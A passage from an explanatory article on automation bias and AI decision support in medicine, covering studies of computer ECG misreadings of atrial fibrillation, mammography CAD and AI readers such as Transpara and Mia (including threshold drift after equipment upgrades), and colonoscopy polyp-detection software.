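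The false report made no significant difference to how the residents read the ECG. But 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10% of the others. Even among residents who read the ECG as showing ischemia, 54% recommended the procedure with the report and 25% without it. Those who saw the report may have treated it as a second opinion that confirmed their own. The experiment used a single ECG, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in other cases. Still, a hospital that counts only the false readings doctors fail to correct could underestimate the harm from false reports.

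### When doctors ignore a correct report

Doctors can also rely on a program too little. In *The impact of an ECG computer analysis program on the cardiologist's interpretation* (1983), nine readers interpreted the ECGs of 180 patients whose diagnoses were based on evidence other than the ECG. Their average accuracy was 54% on their own and 62% after they saw the computer's report. The computer alone was right in 76% of cases, so the readers would have been more accurate if they had copied every report.

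This was the Veterans Administration's statistical program, and many cardiologists were uncomfortable with its probabilities. They may have trusted it less than a program that followed their own method of reasoning.

### False reports of atrial fibrillation in practice

Atrial fibrillation is a good test of whether doctors correct the computer in practice. It increases the risk of stroke, so doctors often treat it with anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. A patient who takes them for atrial fibrillation they don't have is exposed to that risk without any benefit. Researchers can find these misdiagnoses fairly easily by searching an archive for ECGs that the computer labeled as atrial fibrillation and asking experts to read them again.

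*Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004) examined 2,298 ECGs, from 1,085 patients, on which the computer had diagnosed atrial fibrillation. The diagnosis was wrong on 442 of the ECGs (19%), which came from 382 patients. For 92 of these patients (24%), the doctor who had ordered the ECG did not correct the mistake. As a result, 39 patients received inappropriate treatment, such as anticoagulants or drugs to control heart rhythm, and 90 had unnecessary tests.

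Another 43 of the 382 patients (11%) received a final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, the kind that comes and goes. This mistake is hard to undo because a normal ECG later does not contradict the diagnosis.

In *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bae, Lee and colleagues (2012) found far fewer uncorrected mistakes. Two cardiologists reread 10,279 ECGs and found 98 false reports of atrial fibrillation and 119 true cases that the computer had mistaken for another rhythm. Only 17 of these 217 mistakes (7.8%) remained uncorrected. But a mistake also counted as corrected if the computer got a repeat ECG right, so doctors did not make all the corrections. Lindow and colleagues give this study's correction rate as 85% instead of 92%, possibly because they counted only the false reports of atrial fibrillation.

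Lindow and colleagues studied 31 primary care centers in southern Sweden. Over six months in 2016, the centers' shared program reported atrial fibrillation or the related atrial flutter in 988 patients, and 89 of the reports were wrong. The error rate was 34% for flutter reports and 7% for fibrillation reports. The researchers found the doctor's own reading for 77 of the 89 patients, and in 36 of those cases (47%) the doctor had accepted the computer's mistake. Twelve patients wrongly started anticoagulants, and ten went to an emergency department.

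| Study | Setting | Atrial fibrillation reports that were wrong | Mistakes left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogun and colleagues, 2004 | Hospital | 19% | 24% |
| Bae and colleagues, 2012 | Hospital | 10% | 8%, including missed fibrillation |
| Lindow and colleagues, 2019 | Primary care | 9%, including flutter | 47% |

In Bogun and colleagues' study, about 8% of patients with a computer diagnosis of atrial fibrillation had a mistake that nobody corrected, compared with about 4% or 5% in Sweden. The Swedish rate was lower because the program made fewer mistakes, even though the doctors there corrected the smallest share of them.

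None of the 12 Swedish patients who wrongly took anticoagulants had a major bleed. This is not very reassuring, because the usual rate is about three or four major bleeds per 100 patients a year. At that rate, we would expect at most half a bleed among 12 patients in a full year.

The studies also cannot show how many of the uncorrected mistakes resulted from automation bias, because no comparable doctors read the same ECGs without the computer's report. Smith, the emergency doctor who collected the missed occlusions, reports that when another conventional program was wrong about atrial fibrillation, the doctors using it were right only 62% of the time. Smith concludes that the computer misled them. It may well have, but residents in Tsai's trial scored only 57% on ECGs that the computer had misread, even without seeing its reading.

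### Why some doctors correct more mistakes

Skill is probably part of the explanation. Primary care doctors have to know something about nearly every disease, and few are expert at ECGs. In nine of the Swedish cases, the doctor asked a cardiologist for help, and the cardiologist corrected the mistake every time. This probably overstates how well cardiologists would do in general, since a doctor who asks for help already suspects a problem.

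The mistakes were also hard to spot. Extra heartbeats caused about half of the false Swedish reports by making the rhythm irregular, which can mislead people as well as programs. Programs tend to fail on ECGs that people also find difficult, so a doctor's accuracy on ordinary ECGs poorly predicts how many of the computer's mistakes that doctor will catch.

Primary care doctors had little practice at catching the software's mistakes. An average health center received about 32 reports of atrial fibrillation or flutter in six months, and about 29 of them were correct. The 89 mistakes came to about three per center, spread among its doctors.

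Hospital doctors also have more chances to notice a mistake, because their patients often have several ECGs and see several doctors. In Sweden, half of the patients with a false report had come for a routine visit and only 3% had palpitations, so the doctor usually had little besides the ECG to go on.

Lindow and colleagues suggest adding a check just before treatment begins. Swedish patients who start anticoagulants already go to a special clinic, and five of the 12 wrongly treated patients got a correct diagnosis there or at another follow-up visit. An expert at the clinic could reread every patient's ECG. This would be much less work than rereading all 15,799 ECGs the health centers recorded in those six months. It would not help patients whose atrial fibrillation the computer had missed.

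At the Los Angeles hospital whose records Chiu and colleagues studied, doctors' editing of the computer's ECG reports did not rise steadily with experience. Doctors with less than 15 years of experience edited 25% of the reports, compared with 42% for those with 16 to 23 years and 28% for those with more than 36. An edit is not necessarily a correction, and eight doctors had read more than half of the ECGs in the sample.

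### Cancers without a mark

Manufacturers of CAD programs for mammography tell radiologists never to dismiss a suspicious area because the program did not mark it. Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003) ran an experiment with 19 Italian radiologists and found signs that some may do so anyway.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a test in which 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms that screening had passed as normal. Thirty-one of the women had developed cancer within two years of screening. The radiologists first read the mammograms without the software, then read them again one or two weeks later with printouts of its marks. The software had left 16 of the cancers unmarked. Without the printouts, the radiologists suspected cancer in 77 of their 304 readings of those 16 cases. With the printouts, they suspected it in only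 31 of 304.

The study's main result leaves out this drop. Because CAD is supposed to add recalls and never remove them, the researchers counted every cancer that a radiologist had found unaided as found with CAD too. On that basis, CAD raised the number of readings that caught a cancer from 190 to 248 out of 589. Using the actual second readings of the unmarked cancers would reduce the 248 to at most 202, a gain of at most 12 readings instead of 58.

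The session with CAD always came second, so something other than the missing marks could have changed the radiologists' judgment. Fifteen of the 16 unmarked cancers showed only minimal signs, which radiologists had seen mainly in hindsight. The radiologists suspected cancer in 25% of the unaided readings of these mammograms, not far above the 17% of healthy women they recalled, so some of the 77 correct suspicions were probably luck.

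### Does a bigger mark persuade?

Later versions of ImageChecker showed a larger mark when the program calculated a higher probability of cancer. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) examined how radiologists' decisions related to these marks. Eight British readers used the program on mammograms from 1996, and the women's later health was already on record by the time of the study.

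The readers recalled 82% of the women with cancer when a mark was on the cancer and 15% when it was not. Among healthy women, they recalled 7% of those with a mark anywhere and 2% of those without one. When a mark was on a cancerous mass, they recalled 94% of the women if the mark was large and 71% if it was small.

These figures could reflect strong automation bias or none. The program and the radiologist use the same image, so an obvious tumor will get a large mark from the program and a recall from the radiologist, even if the radiologist ignores the mark. To measure the mark's influence, researchers would have to vary its size at random on the same image.

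Gilbert and colleagues point out that the readers recalled 29 women whose cancer the software had not marked, and conclude that missing marks did not mislead them. But the readers did not recall another 164 women with unmarked cancers. Many of those cancers were found years later and may have been invisible in 1996, so the study cannot show whether the missing marks misled the readers.

### Radiologists who ignored the marks

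The best evidence against strong automation bias in mammography comes from an experiment by Elodia Cole and colleagues at the Medical University of South Carolina, reported in *CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance* (Yee, 2014). Twenty-nine radiologists each read 300 digital mammograms, half of which showed cancer. They rated each mammogram before and after seeing the marks from one of two CAD programs, and left about 98% of their ratings unchanged.

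Radiologists ignored many of the programs' correct marks along with the false ones. On average, they found about half of the cancers unaided, while the programs marked about three quarters. Seeing the marks raised the radiologists' sensitivity by only about two percentage points, and their specificity fell by one or two. The average radiologist must therefore have missed more than a fifth of the cancers even though the program had marked them.

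Eight of the 29 radiologists became significantly more accurate with CAD. Cole's team found no pattern of CAD helping less experienced radiologists, although earlier studies had suggested one.

The results from Italy and South Carolina may differ because the radiologists saw the marks at different points in their reading. Cole's radiologists had just recorded an opinion when the marks appeared, and people do not readily reverse an opinion they have just given. The Italian radiologists had the marks beside them as they read each mammogram, before they had formed an opinion. A radiologist in a busy clinic who looks at the marks early is in much the same position. Like the Plano study, Cole's experiment cannot show whether radiologists search less carefully when they expect the program's marks. Lehman and colleagues found that the same radiologists caught fewer cancers with CAD than without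 it, which raises that possibility, though this was a subgroup result.

Radiologists also had good reason to ignore CAD marks, since nearly all of them were false, whereas about 90% of the Swedish reports of atrial fibrillation were right. Ignoring the marks and trusting the reports were therefore both sensible habits, but they led doctors to dismiss some correct marks and accept some wrong reports.

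### Experiments with AI suggestions

Newer AI programs for mammography can suggest a conclusion about the whole image instead of just marking places on it. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested how radiologists respond to such suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each one, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

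| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are far larger than the nine points in Tsai's trial, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the drops combine the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The same comparison in Tsai's trial gives a gap of 20 points, from 68% accuracy with correct suggestions to 48% with wrong ones. A wrong rating also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer, because a radiologist can choose a neighboring category and still send the woman for more tests. Even so, the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion, which is hard to explain without some automation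 bias.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that experience gave more protection. Nine readers searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), both with and without AI findings. On scans where the AI findings were false, inexperienced readers saw nothing abnormal in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only seven of 30 with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 19 of 30 both times. The study had too few readers to show that experts are immune to false AI findings.

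Doctors can change their minds after seeing AI output for good or bad reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised their assessments of mammograms. When they changed the rating, some had noticed a finding they had overlooked, while others trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Becoming more confident without looking at the image again is a problem if the AI is wrong, because a confident doctor is less likely to ask a colleague.

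### Whether reliance changes over the years

Doctors might learn to ignore a program that raises many false alarms, or come to trust one that is usually right.

There is some evidence that radiologists learn to ignore false marks. Gilbert and colleagues cite several studies in which readers got better at dismissing them with practice. They trained their own readers for two months on sets of mammograms in which the share of cancers fell from 25% to 5%, to get them used to false marks. Fenton's first study found extra recalls and Lehman's did not, which is also consistent with radiologists learning to ignore false marks. But the two studies covered different clinics and different kinds of mammogram, so they do not show that individual radiologists changed.

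There is less evidence that doctors' trust in the software grew. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, expecting these to make the AI credible. Because all the radiologists saw them, the experiment cannot show how much difference they made.

If trust does grow as programs improve, patients will benefit less than they would from the gain in accuracy alone. Suppose a program makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 readings and doctors correct 80 of them, leaving 20. A better version makes only 25 mistakes, but doctors trust it more and correct just five. That also leaves 20, so patients are no safer even though the program makes a quarter as many mistakes.

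The Los Angeles records cover 13 years, long enough for such a change to appear, but the falling edit rate does not show whether one occurred. Chiu and colleagues could not account for the improvements in the software, turnover among doctors, or changes in the hospital's practices. The experiments are even less informative about long-term change, because most lasted a single session or a few weeks. Lehman and colleagues compared the same radiologists with and without CAD, but did not compare their early and late use of it.

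To measure growing trust directly, researchers would have to test the same doctors every year. Each test would include a few cases with known program errors and similar cases without the program's output, and researchers would check whether the doctors corrected fewer errors over time.

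## Neural-network mammography readers and the effect of equipment changes

The CAD programs of the 1990s looked for features that engineers had chosen, such as clusters of small bright spots. Newer programs are neural networks that learn from examples which features matter. Developers supply a large collection of mammograms with known results, and training adjusts the network until its output matches those results. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the German company Vara used more than two million images. The known results came from radiologists' reports, biopsies and, for healthy women, a later screening.

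The newer programs still mark suspicious places, but they also give the whole examination a single score. Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, scores each suspicious region and uses a lookup table to convert the highest score to a number from 1 to 10, as *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* explains. The company sets the scale so that roughly 10% of examinations get each number, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*. A score of 10 therefore puts a mammogram in roughly the most suspicious tenth, but the woman still probably does not have breast cancer. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) scored 117,709 Norwegian examinations in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, and screening had found cancer in only 5.4% of those that scored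 10.

A single score lets clinics use the software in new ways. They can have one radiologist read the low-scoring mammograms and two read the rest, replace one of two readers with the software, or have it check mammograms that radiologists have passed as normal.

### The warning from 2022

Joann Elmore, who had worked on Fenton's 2007 study of CAD, and the radiologist Christoph Lee feared that hospitals would adopt the new programs as hastily as they had adopted CAD. Elmore and Lee (2022) drew four lessons from CAD in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, and AuntMinnie's *What lessons can be learned from mammography CAD?* summarizes them. They argued that researchers should study how the timing and form of a program's output affect radiologists, and that insurers should pay for better results for patients, such as fewer cancers found between screenings, and not just for better test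 scores. They also wanted regulators to keep evaluating programs after clearance and lawmakers to settle who is liable for a missed cancer.

They were concerned that a company could win FDA clearance with a small reader study showing that its program was no worse than CAD, which had not improved accuracy in practice. Lee explained in UW Medicine's *Mammography experts caution against assuming AI's benefit* that such a study might include 100 cancers among 240 mammograms, and that radiologists who know this look harder for cancer than they normally would. Lee also worried that a program might be out of date by the time a long study produced results.

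American clinics had been slow to give up CAD. More than 92% of imaging facilities still used it in 2016, nine years after Fenton's first study.

### The Swedish trial

The best evidence of the kind Elmore and Lee wanted comes from Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with Transpara version 1.7.0. In the AI group, one radiologist read each mammogram that Transpara scored from 1 to 9, and two read each one it scored 10. The radiologists could also see the program's marks.

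*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the radiologists' workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) added the trial's main result, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers found between screenings after a woman has been told that her mammogram is normal.

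| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and the number of false alarms was almost the same (772 and 765). They also found 24% more invasive cancers, an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance. The American studies of CAD had not shown such an increase.

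The result for interval cancers is less clear. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference between 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 with double reading could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial showed that AI-supported reading was not much worse than double reading by this measure, but not that it was better.

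The sensitivity figures also need careful interpretation. Adding the interval cancers to those found at screening gives 420 known cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Because women were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Double reading would probably have found many of the 65 extra cancers at a later screening. Others might never have caused harm, but two years of follow-up is too short to tell how many. Of the 76 additional cancers found at screening, 23 had not spread beyond where they began, although about half of those were high-grade.

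In a comment on an article by the cardiologist Eric Topol, Elmore cautioned against applying the Swedish results to the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, false alarms are more common and many clinics use three-dimensional images. ScreenPoint Medical's *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* nevertheless cites the 44% reduction in workload. Most of that reduction came from dropping second readings, which American clinics generally don't perform.

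A Korean study, AI-STREAM, is closer to American practice because a single radiologist read each mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports that radiologists in that study found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in recalls. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist and an AI program found about as many cancers as two radiologists. The review advises against averaging such studies with MASAI because they tested different uses of AI. Elmore is helping lead an American trial, PRISM.

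### Germany and Hungary

The German study, PRAIM, was much larger than MASAI but not randomized. Eisemann and colleagues, who included staff from Vara, analyzed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose whether to use Vara's program. It marked 57% of the mammograms as normal and flagged the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged a flagged mammogram normal, the program displayed an alert prompting a second look.

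This timing addresses one of Elmore and Lee's concerns, because the radiologist forms an opinion before seeing the alert. But the "normal" tag was visible in the list of waiting mammograms, and some radiologists used it to decide which software to open. They read the tagged mammograms in Vara's viewer and the rest in their usual one, partly because Vara's viewer at first lacked a useful zoom function. The comparison group therefore had more of the suspicious mammograms.

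The researchers had to change their analysis plan to correct for this. They gave the most weight to mammograms that, based on the program's tag and the pair of radiologists, were about equally likely to be read with or without AI.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000, before correction | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, after correction | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, before correction | 4.4% | 3.8% |
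| Women recalled, after correction | 3.7% | 3.8% |

More than half of the reported 17.6% gain in detection comes from the correction. Some correction was clearly necessary, and the researchers' checks support the one they chose, but the result is less secure than one from a randomized trial. Detection rose by one cancer per 1,000 women. DCIS, the early form that CAD also tended to reveal, accounted for about 0.6 per 1,000 of that increase. Invasive cancer accounted for 0.4 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues did not yet have figures for interval cancers.

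It is also unclear how carefully the radiologists read the mammograms tagged as normal. They spent a median of 16 seconds on each, versus 30 seconds on those with no tag or alert. The shorter time may be sensible, since an obviously normal mammogram takes less time to read. They still found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged mammograms in the AI group. They rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and only later follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

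In Hungary, a screening provider tried a more cautious approach, adding a program called Mia as an extra reader after the usual two radiologists. If they had passed a mammogram as normal but Mia flagged it, another radiologist reviewed it. The provider started at one site, expanded the pilot to four and began routine use in July 2022.

| | One-site pilot | Four-site pilot | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|
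| Women screened | 3,746 | 9,112 | 15,953 |
| Mammograms reviewed because of Mia | 396 | 1,024 | 1,186 |
| Extra women recalled | 6 | 22 | 48 |
| Extra cancers found | 6 | 13 | 11 |
| Extra cancers per 1,000 women | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The four-site pilot included the women from the first site, so the first two columns overlap. In routine use, the extra reader continued to find cancers, but at half the rate of the pilots, and the PPV of the extra recalls fell from 59% in the larger pilot to 23%. The provider had raised Mia's threshold to reduce the workload, which could explain why Mia helped find fewer cancers, but a higher threshold should normally make the flags more reliable. The PPV more likely fell because one radiologist decided alone in routine use, whereas three experienced radiologists had examined each flagged mammogram in the larger pilot. The original two readers had also found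 a larger share of the known cancers by then, leaving fewer for Mia to add.

As in the sequential studies of CAD, the extra reader in this design could only add to the cancers already found. The results are good evidence that it found some cancers that two radiologists had missed, but they cannot show whether fewer women later developed interval cancers.

European researchers have learned something from CAD. They ran a large randomized trial and waited to count the cancers that screening had missed. But when Lund University announced the final results, the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, said that many Swedish regions had already begun to use AI in screening. None of these studies was designed to test what happens when a hospital changes its equipment.

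### A threshold that failed in Scotland

A review for the UK National Screening Committee had found too little evidence to introduce AI into breast screening, partly because few studies had tested a preset threshold in a new place. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, De Vries and colleagues ran such a test on version 2.0.1 of the AI reader Mia, using stored mammograms of 55,916 women from northeast Scotland. Clinics took the images between April 2016 and March 2019 on five machines of the same make and model. Radiologists read them without Mia, so its output did not affect anyone's care.

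Mia gives each examination a score between 0 and 1. Its manufacturer, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had set the threshold for recall at 0.1117. At that threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Mia's AUC was 0.95, so it was good at ranking women by their risk of cancer, but the threshold was far too low for these images. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from an older mammography machine by the same maker, but not on images from the model used here.

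The researchers gave the company a sample of the Scottish examinations, and it calculated a new threshold of 0.2938. They then plotted each machine's monthly recall rate. The rate jumped on four of the machines, each on a different date, and stayed high.

Information stored with the images showed the cause, an upgrade of the mammography machine's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8 that coincided with each jump. (These are not Transpara version numbers.) Mia itself had not changed, but its monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% with the old machine software and between 23.8% and 38.6% with the new.

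The staggered upgrade dates make other explanations unlikely. According to the researchers' code, one machine was upgraded around September 2016 and the others between February and May 2019. A change in the women attending screening, or a seasonal effect, should have caused a jump at the same time on machines still running the old software. The radiologists also performed much as before. The first reader's specificity was 95.1% before the upgrades and 95.6% after.

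The company then set separate thresholds of 0.2712 for the old software and 0.4319 for the new. The researchers tested both thresholds on 45,444 examinations that the company had not used to set them.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 98.3% | 52.1% | 48.3% |
| Mia, separate thresholds | 91.4% | 87.6% | 13.0% |
| First radiologist | 86.1% | 95.2% | 5.4% |

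Even the adjusted program would have recalled more than twice as many women as the first radiologist, partly because of how the company chose the thresholds. Its formula set them where sensitivity and specificity were equal, which treats a 1% loss of either as equally bad. But there were about 150 women without a detected cancer for every woman with one, so specificity of 87.6% meant 5,619 false alarms alongside 277 correct ones. A clinic could choose a higher threshold, which would cause fewer false alarms but miss more cancers. How many false alarms to accept for each additional cancer found is a medical judgment.

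The sensitivity figures count only cancers that ordinary screening had found. Mia also flagged 47 of the 138 women who later had an interval cancer. It might have helped find some of those cancers earlier, but for at least 15 of the 47, radiologists who re-examined the mammogram could see no sign of the cancer.

### How new image processing can change the score

De Vries and colleagues did not identify which part of the upgrade affected Mia, but an upgrade can affect such a program by changing how images are processed. A mammography machine measures how much radiation passes through each point of the breast. The raw picture is hard to read, so the machine's software adjusts the contrast, sharpens edges and reduces noise before a radiologist sees it. A program that reads these processed images has learned what cancer and healthy tissue look like after a particular kind of processing.

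If an upgrade sharpens the image slightly more, a radiologist may hardly notice or may find it easier to read. But small bright spots and crisp edges can be signs of cancer, and the network may now find more of them in healthy tissue. The same network then gives a different score because its input has changed.

A small increase in scores can cause many more false alarms because many healthy women score just below the threshold. Among 1,000 healthy women, for example, 100 might score above a threshold of 0.30 before an upgrade, and another 200 might score between 0.20 and 0.30. If the upgrade added 0.10 to every score, all 200 would cross the threshold and the number of false alarms would triple. Most women with cancer would already have scored well above 0.30, so the program would detect few additional cancers. The order of the scores would stay the same, so the AUC would too, and raising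 the threshold to 0.40 would restore the earlier results.

Real upgrades are unlikely to raise all scores equally. If scores rise more for some kinds of breast tissue than for others, their ranking changes and no single threshold can fully correct for this. The Scottish data cannot show whether this happened. With the adjusted threshold, sensitivity was 83.9% on the machine that had the new software for most of the study, compared with 90.5% to 93.6% on the three other main machines. But only 31 women screened on that machine had cancer, so the difference could be due to chance.

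This problem was easy to spot once someone looked at each machine's results separately. If a machine screens 300 women a month, a rise in the recall rate from 10% to 30% increases the number of flags from 30 to 90. An upgrade that lowered the scores would be more dangerous, because fewer flags could look like an improvement while the program was missing cancers.

Resetting the threshold properly also takes time. To calculate the threshold for the new software, the company used 97 examinations with cancer, including 35 that the researchers had to add because there were too few. Screening here detects about eight cancers per 1,000 women, so finding 97 would take roughly eight months on all the machines. A clinic could act sooner by choosing a threshold that brings the share of flagged women back to its old level. This doesn't require knowing who has cancer, so it cannot confirm that the program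 still finds as many cancers.

### When the AI program changes too

Manufacturers also update the AI programs. Larsen and colleagues compared Transpara 1.7, the version used in the Swedish trial, with its successor, 2.1, on the same Norwegian mammograms. For cancers found at screening, the new version raised the AUC, the usual measure, from 0.949 to 0.976. It gave the top score to 93.5% of these cancers, up from 87.1%.

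The new version did no better on interval cancers. The old version gave the top score of 10 to 90 of the 200, and the new version gave it to 89, with 24 cancers losing that score and 23 others gaining it. Eleven cancers found at screening also lost it, including three that both radiologists had considered at least moderately suspicious. Under the Swedish procedure, one radiologist instead of two would now read these mammograms.

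Radiologists had found all the screening cancers without AI, so a new version can improve on those by agreeing with radiologists more often. But the benefit in the Swedish trial came from finding cancers that two radiologists would have missed, and the interval cancers are the better guide to that. Larsen and colleagues suggest that version 2.1 might find even more cancers than the trial did. That is possible, but their results for interval cancers give little reason to expect it.

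A project in Moscow followed a different program through several updates. *Implementation of an artificial intelligence-based system for mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, August 2026) reports seven tests on a set of 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer. The AUC was 0.83, 0.78, 0.84, 0.89, 0.89, 0.87 and finally 0.92. In every test, it was 0.01 to 0.09 below the figure the developer had claimed.

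The program probably improved over the whole period, but the smaller changes mean little. Sensitivity fell from 90% in the fifth test to 81% in the sixth, but with 50 cancers this is a difference of only four or five women. The researchers also monitored the program in routine use, where an expert's rating of its output rose from 54% to 80%. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the updates from changes in the images and in how clinics worked. The Moscow project therefore shows that a city can keep testing a program as it changes, but it provides little evidence about how a fixed program drifts.

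The Swedish trial is good evidence that one radiologist can safely read most mammograms when a program as accurate as Transpara 1.7 does the sorting, but it is weaker evidence that version 2.1 is that accurate. The Norwegian comparison provides some of the missing evidence, but it did not test how radiologists would respond to the new scores, and all its images came from one manufacturer's machines. The Scottish study showed that even a software upgrade on the same machine can triple the number of recalls. And because the Swedish trial could not rule out an increase of up to 18% in interval cancers, a slightly worse version could exceed the 20% limit without anyone noticing.

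A new trial for every version is not realistic. The Swedish trial took almost five years from the first participant to its main result, and by then version 2.1 had been available for more than a year. Vara updated the AI models in its program three times during the 20 months of the German study. A clinic could run the new version in the background for a while, on the same mammograms as the old one, and ask radiologists to review the cases where the two disagree. This would quickly reveal a jump in recalls or an obvious cancer that the new version missed. The clinic would still have to wait for interval cancers to appear to find out whether the new version misses more of them.

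## Colonoscopy software and the skill of doctors working without it

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while pulling the tube back out. The doctor is mainly looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, because removing them prevents some cancers. The doctor has to notice a growth while it is on the screen, whereas a radiologist can look at a mammogram again.

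Several clinics have used detection software for only some of their colonoscopies, so researchers can study how doctors who are used to the software perform without it. They can look for deskilling, a loss of unaided skill after working with a program.

### What the software does and what clinics measure

*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*, a 2026 review, estimates that doctors miss 20% to 26% of adenomas in routine practice. Xu (2026), in *Comparative Efficacy of Different AI Systems for Polyp Detection by Size*, gives two main reasons: the doctor fails to recognize a growth that is in view, or the camera never shows the part of the lining where the growth is. Software can help only with growths that are in view.

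The software is a neural network trained on images and videos in which people marked the polyps (growths on the bowel lining). It analyzes the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and some systems also make a sound. The doctor decides whether to remove the growth, and a laboratory examines any removed tissue to see whether it is an adenoma.

Clinics usually measure performance by the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Unlike sensitivity, the ADR can be calculated without knowing how many adenomas the doctor missed. But it depends on the patients as well as the doctor. The Polish study *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports an ADR of 36% for patients aged 60 or over and 15% for younger ones. The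 ADR also doesn't count adenomas found after the first, so a doctor who removes one adenoma and misses four others scores the same as one who removes all five. Doctors take the measure seriously because patients of doctors with a high ADR are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

### Trials and routine use

Randomized trials show a clear gain in detection with the software. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection* (Soleymanjahi, Huebner and colleagues, 2024) pooled 44 trials with 36,201 patients. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 36.7% without the software and 43.7% with it. (The abstract gives 44.7%, but its counts, 7,098 of 16,253, come to 43.7%.) Examinations took about half a minute longer with the software.

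Studies of routine use have been less encouraging. Harsh Patel and colleagues pooled eight nonrandomized studies with 9,782 patients and found no significant difference in ADR, which was 44% with the software and 38% without it. The confidence interval for the relative difference ran from 3% lower to 28% higher, a range that includes the 21% gain in the pooled trials. The result therefore doesn't show that the software fails in practice, although people often cite it as evidence of that.

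Some randomized trials in everyday settings also found little or no improvement. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* (Maas, Rath and colleagues, 2024) reported an adenoma detection rate of 38.4% in 250 patients whose doctors used the software and 37.7% in 247 whose doctors did not. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size could not rule out a gain of nine percentage points. A German trial with 914 patients at private practices found no significant improvement, according to ReachMD. The doctors in both trials were experienced.

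The largest test of ordinary use took place at US veterans' hospitals. Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, compared 42 randomly chosen facilities that received the software with 97 that did not. The ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the equipped facilities and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a 4.9-point difference between the two changes. So the software can help in routine practice, though by less than the seven points found in the pooled trials.

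### Why the gains differ

Doctors in a trial know when the software is on. Patel's team, quoted by MDedge, suggests these doctors may feel pressure to show a benefit. A doctor who expects the software to help might search harder with it, or less carefully without it, and either would inflate the measured gain.

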